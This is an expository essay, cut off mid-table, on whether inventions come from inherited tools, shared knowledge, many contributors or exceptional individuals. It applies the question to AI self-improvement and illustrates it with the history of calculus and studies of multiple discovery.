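# Collective and individual sources of cumulative technological progress, and what they imply for self-improving AI

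## What is in dispute and the terms needed

Technological progress is cumulative when each invention builds on earlier ones, producing devices and methods that nobody could have devised from nothing. Historians, economists and students of cultural evolution broadly agree that most technology has developed this way. They disagree about how much of the progress comes from the tools and knowledge that a generation inherits, how much from the number of people at work, and how much from a few exceptional individuals. Since the 1960s the disagreement has also mattered to people who think about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them expect that an AI system able to design AI systems could keep improving itself with little outside help. How plausible that is depends partly on what invention has required so far.

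### The three inputs

The British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster by himself from raw materials. *How I built a toaster* (Thwaites, 2010) describes how he bought the cheapest model he could find, for a few pounds, and took it apart. He counted about 400 parts made of more than a hundred materials, and cut the list of materials to five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel. Make's *Text Tool* reports that the project took nine months and cost £1,187.54. Thwaites plugged his toaster into the mains once, and it toasted for about five seconds before the heating element melted.

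Thomas Thwaites nearly failed to make even the iron, as he recounted in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Becoming a goat to avoid existential dread (with Thomas Thwaites)* (2024). He dragged a suitcase of ore back to London from a disused mine near the Welsh border. Jan Cilliers, a professor of mineral extraction, sent him to the library, where he found no help in the undergraduate textbooks but did find a woodcut of men smelting iron in an old mining book by Georg Agricola. Thwaites copied their method in a car park, using a chimney pot as the furnace and a leaf blower as the bellows. After 15 hours he had a lump of metal that shattered whenever he heated and hammered it. He then used his mother's microwave oven, following a patent for industrial microwave furnaces, and got usable pieces about the size of a coin.

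Three inputs went into those pieces of iron and the rest of the toaster. Prior tools are the instruments, machines and notations that earlier people made. Here they include the leaf blower, the microwave oven, the old phone chargers Thwaites used to extract copper from polluted mine water, and the jeweller's rolling machines that turned the copper into wire. Shared knowledge is what people have found out and made available to others, such as the woodcut and the patent. Many contributors are other people who work on parts of the problem, such as the professor, the miner who took him underground and the staff of the recycling plant where he found plastic for the case.

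These overlap, since a tool carries knowledge that its user need not have. Thwaites could heat ore in a microwave oven without knowing how to build one. They are still worth distinguishing, because any one can be missing while the others remain. Thwaites tried to do without most of the contributors but kept the library and many tools. Even so, he found that the smaller the scale he worked on, the older the method he needed, because modern methods require a modern plant and its workforce. Cilliers had spent his career on the mathematics of bubbles, which matter in one step of separating metal from powdered rock. He told Thwaites that nobody could now repeat the Iron Age in the old way. Early smelters relied on rich ore near the surface, and people mined that out long ago.

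In *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read (1958), an American campaigner for free markets, traced an ordinary pencil back to cedar from Oregon and northern California, graphite from Ceylon and clay from Mississippi, then to the people who made the saws, ships and railway engines used to obtain and transport these materials. He concluded that no single person knows how to make a pencil, that millions contribute to making one, and that no "master mind" directs them. Read wanted readers to infer that governments should leave production alone. The pencil example is not enough to support that inference, but his observation that know-how is divided among many people does not depend on it.

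Both stories are about making a thing that already exists. Somebody had to think of the pencil first, and Read's account of production is compatible with the view that a few gifted people did that thinking. Cumulative invention is the further claim that devising a new thing also depends on earlier results, so that the whole exceeds what one person could devise from nothing. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the underlying process the "cultural ratchet". *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes it as knowledge that builds up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. How far the ratchet explains a particular invention is a historical question that people still argue over, even for calculus, where the main tools were notations and theorems.

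### Tacit knowledge and nonrival ideas

The metallurgy textbooks failed Thwaites for two reasons. First, they were meant for readers with access to a smelting plant, so they explained electron shells and reduction reactions but not what to do with a chimney pot. An older book filled that gap. The second gap was harder to fill, because anyone smelting on a small scale has to judge the temperature and the mixture of gases from the colour of the flame and the smell. Thwaites told Clearer Thinking that he would have needed an apprenticeship with a medieval metallurgist to learn this. Know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly through practice or personal contact is called tacit knowledge. It can disappear when the last practitioner stops teaching, even if the written knowledge survives.

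Thwaites did get his iron without the apprenticeship, though. The microwave oven let him run many quick trials, and Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering* reports that he varied the times, crucibles, charcoal mixtures and grade of ore. So a better tool and enough experiments can sometimes replace a tacit skill. This is only one man's anecdote, and his success was limited. Spring steel required far more control than he could manage, so his toaster has no spring to pop up the toast.

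Ideas differ from ore in another way. Thwaites used up his ore when he fed it into the furnace, but reading the patent did not use up the idea in it. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A patent holder may have a legal right to stop people from using the idea, but that restricts access without using anything up. Economists' models of growth start from nonrivalry because a discovery made once can serve any number of users. However, the means of spreading and applying ideas are often rival. A master smelter can train only so many apprentices at a time. A developer can copy a trained AI model at little cost, but every copy needs computing hardware to run, and two copies cannot both have full use of the same chip at the same moment.

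### Good's argument

The claim that a machine might do without all this goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

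In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the reasoning in three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step. A machine better than people at designing machines can design one better than people could, so if people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself, and the process repeats. This requires that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and that each machine does what it is capable of doing. Chalmers allows the conclusion to fail if "defeaters" intervene, by which he means disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. In a note he grants that a shortage of resources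 is awkward to classify, because it might stop a system from using a capacity it has, or it might mean that the system never had the capacity.

The three inputs matter in that awkward case. Good compared his machine with one person at a time, but the people who build computers rely on inherited tools, a large literature and many colleagues, much as pencil-makers do. A machine that outperforms every individual designer does not necessarily outperform all of them working together with those resources. A defender of Good could reply that copying or enlarging the machine would eventually be enough. That may be right, but it is a claim about a large amount of machinery working together, and it needs its own argument.

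Good never supposed that the machine would start from nothing. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was itself constructed, and only then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant development far faster than any science had yet seen. An editor's note at the end of the essay raised something close to an objection from tacit knowledge. On some very hard problems, it suggested, human scientists might keep an advantage because they pick up clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. (The note's example was psychical research.)

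The process in which an AI system helps to build a better successor, which then does the same, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly every technology, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up while outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee such acceleration. An automated laboratory could still slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last, or if it had to wait for something in short supply, so Good's "unquestionably" does not hold in their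 models. They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is much more than Good claimed.

### "A single system" and "without such inputs"

The question of whether a single AI system could keep improving itself without the three inputs has several meanings, because both halves are ambiguous.

"A single system" can mean one running AI model, working on one task at a time. It can also mean everything one developer has: all its models, the thousands of copies it can run at once, its data and its computers. In 1962, Good expected machines to communicate far faster than human committees can by speech. He wrote that if they did so tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writes of a smarter-than-human "agency" so as to include well-coordinated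 groups. Evans and colleagues argue that even one model reasoning through a problem conducts a sort of internal debate, which would also blur the line between one system and several.

"Without such inputs" can mean that the system never had them, or that it has had them and receives no more. Thwaites took his inspiration from a Douglas Adams character, a twentieth-century man stranded among people with very little technology, who expects to transform their society but finds that he can just about make a sandwich. He has had a modern education but receives nothing further. Someone who had grown up with no language and no tools would be much worse off. No current large language model is in that position, because developers train these models on a vast quantity of human writing. The fixed inputs of Cunningham and colleagues are a milder condition than either, because in their models the same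 researchers keep working but no more are added.

Suppose the task is to find a cheaper way to train the next AI model, and that the electricity stays on, since nobody in this debate means to rule that out.

| | Never had the inputs | Has had them, receives no more |
|---|---|---|
| One running model | No. An untrained network has no language, mathematics or programming to start from. | In part. It can propose a change, but has no spare computers on which to train a new model and see whether the change works. |
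| One developer's models, copies, data and computers | Barely a coherent case, since the data and the computers are themselves inherited. With bare hardware, blind search at best. | Quite possibly. Many copies can test proposals on the hardware they have, until the gains shrink or the hardware runs short. |

A critic who says that no mind has ever invented anything in isolation is mostly talking about the left-hand column, while someone who expects rapid self-improvement usually means the bottom right-hand cell. Both could be correct, and a fair amount of their argument comes from not saying which cell they mean. The real disagreement is over how far the system in the bottom right-hand cell would get and how soon it would stall.

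### The positions

Some historians hold that inventions arrive once their ingredients are in place, and cite multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently reach the same result. Others hold that particular individuals changed what people discovered, or at least when. Many economists explain the growth of ideas by the number of researchers and how hard new ideas have become to find. One school of cultural evolution researchers holds that a connected population, or "collective brain", innovates and retains skills, and that individuals mostly draw on it.

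Yudkowsky argues that a machine could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, as humans never could with their brains, and would therefore improve far faster than human civilisation has. He attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, without Hanson's confirmation, the view that any one AI would contribute little to AI research compared with the whole world economy. He also describes a position on which returns shrink so quickly that self-improvement peters out. The AI researcher François Chollet holds that what a mind can achieve depends mostly on the civilisation around it, so a machine could not achieve runaway self-improvement alone. Evans and colleagues expect any intelligence explosion to come from large mixed societies of people and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues think the answer depends on the strength of feedback loops that could in principle be measured. They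 roughly estimate that these loops are still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

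## How calculus was built

Calculus is the mathematics of continuous change. Differential calculus finds how steeply a curve rises at a point, which amounts to drawing the tangent there. Integral calculus finds the areas of shapes with curved edges, which earlier mathematicians called quadrature. Textbooks usually credit Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who worked mostly apart in the 1660s and 1670s. Both built on many earlier results, and enough letters and manuscripts survive for historians to argue in detail about who got what from whom.

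One small problem, finding the area under the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1, is enough to compare the stages. Mathematicians in the third century BC already had the means to find the answer, 1/3. Later methods differ mostly in how much work they take and how many other curves they can handle.

### Areas without equations

Archimedes had no equation for the parabola and knew it by its geometrical properties. He proved that a straight line cuts off from it a segment with exactly four-thirds the area of the triangle on the same base and of the same height. *Archimedes' Quadrature of the Parabola*, from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), gives the proof in modern terms. For the present problem, draw the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first triangle has its third corner at (1/2, 1/4), where the tangent is parallel to that line, and its area is 1/8. Two thinner segments remain.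 A triangle fitted into each has an eighth of the first triangle's area, so the pair adds a quarter as much again, and every later round adds a quarter of the round before:

1/8 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1/8 × 4/3 = 1/6

The area under the straight line is 1/2, so the area under the curve is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.

Archimedes used an exact identity for a finite number of terms rather than summing the infinite series. He then showed that assuming the parabolic segment is either larger or smaller than four-thirds of the triangle leads to a contradiction. This method of exhaustion, which he took from Eudoxus, is rigorous, but it confirms an answer that the mathematician must already have. Archimedes wrote that he had first found the four-thirds ratio through mechanics, by imagining weights on a lever.

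Mathematicians in Kerala, in south-west India, worked separately on infinite sums. Mādhava (c. 1340–1420) found that a circle of diameter d has circumference C = 4d(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …). His own account is lost, but a line of teachers and pupils passed the series on. *India and the Calculus of Trigonometric Functions* (2023) notes that one of them, Jyeṣṭhadeva, set out the reasoning in the *Yuktibhāṣā* around 1530, still entirely in words.

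The 1/3 in Mādhava's series is, in modern terms, the area under y = x² from 0 to 1, and the 1/5 is the area under y = x⁴. According to *Madhava's Pi-Series in the Modern Context* (2026), Mādhava added up many small pieces and approximated sums of powers of whole numbers. The same idea gives the area under y = x² directly. If we divide the base into n equal strips and draw a rectangle on each one just tall enough to cover the curve, the rectangles have a total area of (1² + 2² + … + n²)/n³. Sangwin, in *Intriguing integrals*, simplifies this to 1/3 + 1/(2n) + 1/(6n²). Rectangles that stay under the curve total 1/3 − 1/(2n) + 1/(6n²). As n grows, both totals approach 1/3.

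Mādhava had predecessors too. Ramasubramanian (2022), in *The history and historiography of the discovery of calculus in India*, traces the ideas back over nine centuries, to Āryabhaṭa. One predecessor, Vīrasena, found the volume of a truncated cone around 816 using the sum from Archimedes' problem, 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Ramasubramanian credits Mādhava's school with inventing calculus, "though largely restricted to the consideration of the circular functions".

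There is no good evidence that any of this reached Europe before the nineteenth century. A research project described in George Gheverghese Joseph's *A Passage to Infinity* searched the papers of Jesuit missionaries, the most likely carriers, and found no such evidence. Plofker (2013), reviewing the book, adds that European mathematicians left a full record of their own steps, with no trace of Kerala material. Joseph suggests that navigators or craftsmen might have carried over bare computing rules, but admits that this is speculation. Charles Whish of the East India Company finally described the series in print in 1834, but scholars in Europe largely ignored him for about a century.

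### Equations for curves

In seventeenth-century Italy, Bonaventura Cavalieri compared figures by comparing all their parallel lines, which he called indivisibles. Evangelista Torricelli took up the method. MAA's *The Quadrature of the Parabola* includes a proof that solves the area problem without any summing. At distance x from the origin, the line under the curve has length x² and the line across the unit square has length 1. If a cone sits inside a cylinder of the same base and height, their circular slices at distance x from the cone's tip are also in the ratio x² to 1. The area under the curve is therefore the same fraction of the square as the cone is of the cylinder, which the Greeks had proved to be a third. The argument does not explain why lines with no width should add up to an area.

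Algebra gave mathematicians a more general approach. François Viète had used letters for known as well as unknown quantities, and in the 1630s René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat began to describe curves by equations. Before them, curves had no equations, and each problem about tangents or areas depended on the special properties of one curve (Paradís, Pla and Viader, *Fermat's method of quadrature*, 2008). Descartes could find a tangent by algebra. He looked for a circle that touches the curve without crossing it, which happens when the equation for their meeting points has two equal roots.

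Fermat's way of finding areas used unequal strips. Choose a number r slightly below 1 and mark the base at 1, r, r², r³ and so on. The first strip is 1 − r wide and 1 high, the second is r(1 − r) wide and r² high, the third is r²(1 − r) wide and r⁴ high. Their areas form a geometric progression in which each term is r³ times the one before, so the total is

(1 − r)/(1 − r³) = 1/(1 + r + r²)

For r = 0.9 this is about 0.369, for r = 0.99 about 0.337, and it tends to 1/3 as r approaches 1. The same steps give an area of 1/(n + 1) under y = xⁿ, as *Fermat's Determination of the Area under x^n over [0,b]* shows, and they don't require a formula for sums of nth powers.

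That is a modern transcription. Fermat wrote in Euclid's language of ratios. Stedall (2008), in *Foreshadowings of calculus*, traces the sum of a finite progression to Euclid, its extension to infinitely many terms to Viète, and the method of closing in on an area to Archimedes. John Wallis's *Arithmetica infinitorum* (1656), which handled similar problems by arithmetic, almost certainly prompted Fermat to write up his work in 1658–59. His treatise was not published until 1679, after his death and too late to matter much. Christiaan Huygens complained that it was so obscure and full of misprints that he could get nothing out of it.

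Finding tangents and finding areas still looked like separate problems. But when x moves a little to the right, the area under a curve up to x grows by a thin strip as tall as the curve, so the area grows at a rate equal to the curve's height. Finding an area is therefore the reverse of finding a rate of growth, or slope. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and James Gregory in 1668 and Isaac Barrow in 1670 published geometrical proofs of it. Barrow drew a second curve whose height at each point was the area under the first. He then took the line whose slope the theorem predicts and showed that it touches the second curve without crossing it. *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* (2011) judges the proof rigorous even by modern standards.

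The theorem and a rule for the slopes of powers solve the area problem in one line. The slope of x³/3 is x², so x³/3 is an antiderivative of x². It rises from 0 to 1/3 between x = 0 and x = 1, so the area is 1/3.

| Method | Earlier result it relies on | What y = x³ would need |
|---|---|---|
| Archimedes' triangles | Geometry of the parabola | A new construction |
| Torricelli's slices | A cone is a third of its cylinder | A solid that three dimensions cannot hold |
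| Equal strips | Formula for 1² + 2² + … + n² | A formula for the sum of cubes |
| Fermat's strips | Sum of a geometric progression | The same argument, giving 1/4 |
| Antiderivative | Fundamental theorem, rule for powers | The same rule, giving 1/4 |

For powers of x, Fermat's strips work nearly as well as the antiderivative. They fail on a curve like y = 2x/(1 + x²)² because the strips' areas form no convenient progression. Someone with general rules for slopes can check that y is the slope of −1/(1 + x²) and use that to find an area of 1/2.

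### What Newton and Leibniz added

Barrow had the theorem but no algebraic rules for applying it. Wallis and Fermat found rules for calculating the areas under large families of curves without working from the theorem. Newton and Leibniz each combined the two kinds of result into one general procedure.

Newton recorded that as a student in 1664 he had read Descartes's *Geometry* and borrowed Wallis's works. His biographer Richard Westfall, quoted in a review of Guicciardini's *Isaac Newton on Mathematical Certainty and Method*, dates his discovery of the fundamental theorem to the spring of 1665. Newton treated curves as the paths of moving points and used the curves' equations to work out the speeds, or "fluxions", of the points' coordinates. His largest addition was the systematic use of infinite series. When he could not find an antiderivative directly, he expanded the expression into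 powers of x and applied the power rule to each term. For example, 1/(1 + x²) becomes 1 − x² + x⁴ − …, and the area under it from 0 to 1 becomes 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, which is Mādhava's series for a quarter of π. Newton could find such series for almost any curve he could write down, whereas the Kerala school had found them for the circle.

Leibniz began with sequences of numbers. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 have the differences 1, 3, 5, and adding up the differences gives back 9, so summing and taking differences undo each other. He extended this to curves by treating them as polygons with very many tiny sides. He said a small triangle in a work by Blaise Pascal had shown him how tangents were connected to this. In late 1675 he settled on notation still in use: dx for a tiny difference in x, and ∫, a long s for "sum", for adding up. He also gave rules for finding the differences of products, quotients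 and powers.

Leibniz's notation made some results easier to derive. One of Barrow's theorems concerns the subnormal of a curve, a length equal to the curve's height y times its slope dy/dx. For a curve starting at height zero, the area under a graph of the subnormals is half the square of the curve's final height. Barrow needed a diagram and a geometrical argument to prove this. In Leibniz's symbols, ∫ y (dy/dx) dx = ∫ y dy = ½y², because the dx cancels as though it were an ordinary number. Huygens was a far more experienced mathematician than Leibniz when the two met, but in 1691 he got stuck on an area that the new method could handle. He wrote to Leibniz that the new way of calculating seemed to lead Leibniz to truths he had not even looked for.

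J. M. Child, who translated Barrow's lectures into English, thought that in theory there was "not a pin to choose" between Barrow's geometrical calculus and the algebraic kind, and that the algebraic kind was better only because it was more convenient in practice. He may have been right about the logic, but convenience determines how many problems a person can solve, and whether someone less gifted than Barrow can solve them at all.

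Many expressions have no antiderivative that can be written in familiar functions, and Sangwin notes that there was no procedure for deciding which ones do until computer algebra. Later mathematicians preferred exact formulas where they could get them, and in the 1790s Jean-Étienne Montucla remarked that geometers used Newton's series only when they had no hope of finding an exact formula.

### The priority dispute

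Newton wrote up his methods in 1669 and again in the 1670s, but let them circulate only in manuscript, mainly through the London mathematician John Collins. Leibniz published his rules for tangents in 1684 and his integral calculus in 1686. From 1699 Newton's supporters hinted, and later openly claimed, that Leibniz had stolen the idea. Newton largely wrote the 1712 Royal Society report that found in his favour, and in 1715 he added that second inventors have no rights. Historians now generally hold that the two men discovered calculus independently.

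Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, but he had access to other mathematicians' work. He had already found his basic method when Newton sent him two long letters in 1676, mostly about series, and when Collins let him read one of Newton's manuscripts that October. Barrow's influence is harder to judge. Leibniz bought Barrow's lectures in London in 1673 and later denied owing him anything, but his marginal notes show that he read at least one of the late theorems between 1674 and 1676. *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* also finds that the geometrical proof Leibniz published in 1693 closely resembles Barrow's. Dietrich Mahnke and J. E. Hofmann, who studied the manuscripts, nevertheless concluded that he made his discoveries without Barrow. A proof from 1693 is weak evidence of what influenced Leibniz in 1675, so the likeliest explanation may be that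 he owed Barrow more than he admitted but did not take his notation or rules from him, since Barrow had neither.

The history of calculus gives plenty of support to the view that inventions arrive once their ingredients are in place. Newton and Leibniz reached the general method about ten years apart. Gregory and Barrow published the fundamental theorem two years apart, and Barrow had almost finished his manuscript before he received Gregory's book. Fermat and Gilles de Roberval both knew the approximate rule for sums of powers by 1636, and the Kerala school had used it long before. Jacob Bernoulli wrote in 1691 that anyone who had understood Barrow could hardly miss what Leibniz had found. The mathematician Otto Toeplitz called Barrow the real discoverer of the theorem, "insofar as an individual can ever be given credit" in such a development.

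But Bernoulli was writing after Leibniz had shown how to do it. Other able people had the same books and did not take the step. Fermat could find both tangents and areas but left no record of connecting them. Barrow proved the connection, but the historian Michael Mahoney argues that he did not see it as fundamental. In Kerala, able successors worked on Mādhava's results for some two centuries without extending them much beyond the circle. That could be because the right person never came along, because they had no symbolic algebra for curves, or because astronomy did not require more. Moreover, Guicciardini writes in *Newton and British Newtonians on the Foundations of the Calculus* that the young Newton worked "in perfect and splendid isolation", though this was isolation from colleagues, since he had the works of Descartes and Wallis.

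Newton's secrecy provides a rough test of how much one person mattered, because continental mathematicians built on Leibniz while most of Newton's methods were unavailable in print. Without Newton, the general method would probably have been discovered about ten years later but published hardly any later. There is no similar test of what would have happened without both men. Child doubted that Leibniz, or even Newton, would have completed the algebraic calculus in his lifetime without Barrow, but he was guessing.

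### Britain after Newton

British mathematicians kept Newton's notation, a dot over a letter for its fluxion, for about a century after the dispute. In the traditional account, this did them great harm. Morris Kline, in a widely read 1972 history, called British output trivial compared with the Continent's and blamed reverence for Newton's geometry and hostility to the Continent. Mathematicians using Leibniz's calculus made most of the eighteenth century's progress on Newton's own theory of gravitation.

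Guicciardini, in *The Reception of Newton's Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe*, considers this account "not altogether wrong" but in need of revision. Roger Cotes, Brook Taylor, James Stirling, Abraham De Moivre and Colin Maclaurin all worked with symbols as well as diagrams, and learned from Continental research. Leonhard Euler, Jean d'Alembert and Joseph-Louis Lagrange read Maclaurin's *Treatise of Fluxions* (1742), partly for its new results. Mathematicians also moved fairly easily between the two notations. A French translator of Edmund Stone's textbook replaced Newton's dots with Leibniz's d's, and the Swedish astronomer Daniel Melanderhjelm used Leibniz's notation in one of the best commentaries on Newton's treatise on areas. Guicciardini attributes Newton's limited influence abroad partly to late printing, since Newton's main early treatise did not come out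 until 1736, when it was useful only to learners.

In the 1810s Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock, students at Cambridge, founded the Analytical Society to bring in the Continental notation. They translated a French textbook by Sylvestre Lacroix in 1816, and Peacock published a book of examples in 1820. Students used both books. The three were not the only reformers, and Robert Woodhouse had used the Continental notation at Cambridge before them. A seminar abstract, *Reconsidering the "decline of 18C British mathematics"* (2024), quotes two historians who regard the idea of a decline as "thoroughly nuanced, if not outright debunked". If experts could convert dots to d's when they wanted to, notation by itself does not explain whatever gap there was very well, though it may have mattered more to students.

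### Repairing the foundations

Calculus gave correct answers long before anyone could properly explain why. To find the slope of x³/3, Newton would increase x by a small amount o, work out the rise and divide it by o, which gives x² + xo + o²/3. He then dropped the terms containing o. In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher and bishop George Berkeley objected that o must be nonzero for the division but zero for those terms to be dropped. Leibniz's dx faced the same objection.

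Maclaurin replied in his *Treatise* with proofs in the manner of Archimedes, and many Continental mathematicians accepted them as the definitive answer while continuing to calculate in Leibniz's notation. D'Alembert proposed limits as the foundation, an idea he associated with Newton, and in 1790 the Portuguese mathematician José Anastácio da Cunha anticipated parts of the later work on the foundations. In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy based the subject on limits, and historians generally credit him with the first modern definition of the integral (Klyve 2020, *Beyond Riemann Sums*). Karl Weierstrass later removed the remaining talk of quantities "approaching" one another. On his definition, a quantity has a given limit if, for any margin of error, however small, one can say how close to the limiting case is close enough to keep the quantity within that margin of the limit.

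Fermat's strips show what this achieved. Rectangles that cover the curve total 1/(1 + r + r²), and rectangles that stay under it total r²/(1 + r + r²), so the true area lies between the two. For any r between 0 and 1, the first total is above 1/3 and the second is below it, each by less than 1 − r. Taking r within a millionth of 1 therefore gives the area to within a millionth. The same works for any margin, so the area must be exactly 1/3. The argument uses no infinitely small quantities, and it is much closer to Archimedes' pair of contradictions than to anything Newton or Leibniz wrote when they were finding their results.

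## Historians on why inventions arrive when they do

Sociologists and historians have long used cases like that of Newton and Leibniz to argue about why inventions arrive when they do. If an invention arrives because its ingredients have accumulated, several people could probably have made it, and losing one of them would delay it only a little. But if able people often overlook what is already within reach, the timing depends much more on who happens to be working on what.

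### The case for accumulated prerequisites

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list included photography, the telegraph and sunspots, which four astronomers found in 1611. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place, although nobody can know them in advance, and that inventions do not depend on any single inventor.

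Ogburn supported the list with an argument about ability. He granted that inventors come from the upper end of the range of talent, but thought this range might stay much the same over long periods. If so, talent cannot explain why an invention arrives in one century rather than another, whereas the stock of tools and knowledge changes all the time. Need doesn't explain the timing well either, since people wanted faster transport and fewer infant deaths long before anyone could provide them. Ogburn also thought that the new part of an invention is often small compared with the old part. The makers of the telegraph already had batteries, coils and circuits, and even the sounder and the code had forerunners in the electric bell and the alphabet.

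His colleague S. Colum Gilfillan, a former transportation curator at a Chicago museum according to Ballandonne, wrote a history of the ship from the floating log to the rotor ship, which is driven by spinning cylinders. He treated the ship as an accumulation of small changes. Storer, in his *Introduction* to Robert Merton's collected papers, notes that Gilfillan also set out almost forty "social principles of invention". Gilfillan calculated that an average of 176 years passed between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent, and about another 50 before the invention was in important use. On those figures, inventions are rarely delayed by the lack of an idea.

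The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher left more room for the individual. In 1929 he divided invention into four steps:

1. Perceiving the problem: someone notices an unsatisfied want or an incomplete pattern.
2. Setting the stage: events or thoughts happen to bring together everything the solution needs.
3. Insight: the person sees the essential solution.
4. Critical revision: the person studies the solution, masters it and works it into practice.

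Leibniz fits Usher's account fairly well. Pascal's small triangle set the stage for his insight, and Leibniz's work on rules and notation was the critical revision. Usher based the account partly on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees, which could reach distant fruit only after noticing that a stick lying nearby would help. Similarly, earlier inventors supply what a solution needs, but somebody still has to notice how to use it. Usher thought that setting the stage, the second step in his account, depended on pure chance or on systematic trial and error.

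The economist Brian Arthur calls this "frustratingly vague" in *The structure of invention* (2007) and tries to say what the stage consists of. He defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, and says it always works by exploiting some effect. Radar exploits the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves. The parts of a technology are themselves technologies with their own purposes. A jet engine needs a compressor, the compressor needs a system to set the angle of its vanes, and so on through as many as five or six layers. Arthur counts a technology as a radical invention when it achieves a purpose by a principle new to that purpose. Radar qualifies because people in the 1930s detected distant aircraft by listening for them. James Watt's steam engine does not, because its separate condenser improved Newcomen's engine without changing the principle.

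Invention in Arthur's sense may start from a need that existing methods meet badly, or from a newly found effect that suggests a use. Either way, the inventor has to turn the principle into working parts. Each part raises problems, whose solutions raise further problems, until every problem has a solution that somebody can build. One missing part at any level is enough to delay the whole invention, which explains the timing of inventions more specifically than Ogburn's general appeal to culture. Arthur does not think such combinations arise blindly, though. He points out that radar did not emerge from random variation in 1930s radio circuits.

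The sociologist Robert Merton made the boldest claim. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argues that multiple discoveries suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. These conditions cover all three inputs. He added that this hypothesis was itself discovered more than once. Macaulay, Engels and Einstein were among those who noticed multiple discoveries, and Francis Bacon had set down some of the main ideas about 350 years earlier.

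An obvious objection is that most discoveries are recorded as the work of only one person or team. Merton called these singletons, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 answer that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so singletons are the cases that require special explanation. He thought many of them were forestalled multiples, meaning that other people were on the way to the same result and stopped when they saw it in print. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, provides a partial test because he left many discoveries unpublished. Later scientists could not be forestalled by results they had not seen, and they did make the same discoveries again.

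The legal scholar Mark Lemley applies a similar view to patents. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, he cites surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies and concludes that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He thinks the exceptions often began with an accident or an experimental mistake.

### Why a list gives no rate

Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples shows that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many comparable discoveries were made in the period. If there were 300, about half were multiples, but if there were 300,000, multiples were rare. They took their cases from histories of science, which give space to famous results and disputes over priority. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that no one who compiles such lists surveys the full set of ideas.

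The length of a list also depends on what its compiler counts as the same discovery, as Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged. They left out the circulation of the blood because William Harvey's contribution differed too much from Andrea Cesalpino's, but kept the nebular hypothesis even though Laplace's version was more scientific than Kant's. They also credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived more than 1,800 years apart. The two may have discovered it independently, but the long gap makes this very poor evidence that discoveries happen when conditions are ready for them.

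Independence can be a matter of degree. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus on population. This supports the view that shared knowledge matters, but it also means that their discoveries were not entirely independent, since both men might have missed the idea without Malthus.

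Before Merton, Ogburn rightly remarked that a list of singletons, things invented only once, would prove little, because nobody has reason to reinvent something well known. But if every singleton might have been a multiple, as Merton argued, then no singleton can count against his theory. *Final Multiple Discovery (2026)* reports critics' complaints that the theory leaves singletons unexplained and fits some discoveries much better than others. A fair test needs a sample chosen without regard to how many discoverers each item had and, ideally, a record of what people were doing before anyone published.

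### Measured rates

Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, collected five attempts to get closer to such a sample.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom: survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Academics whom someone had already anticipated on their current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Hill and Stein: structural biology, 1999–2017 | Proteins on which separate teams had completed closely related work | 2.9% |
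| Painter and colleagues: evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | New technical words that several papers introduced in the same year | 197 of 3,488, or 5.6% |
| Bikard: PubMed, a database of biomedical papers | Pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, under 0.04% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds: US patents, 1998–2014 | Official rulings on who invented something first | 1,329 rulings against 6.3 million applications, about 0.02% |

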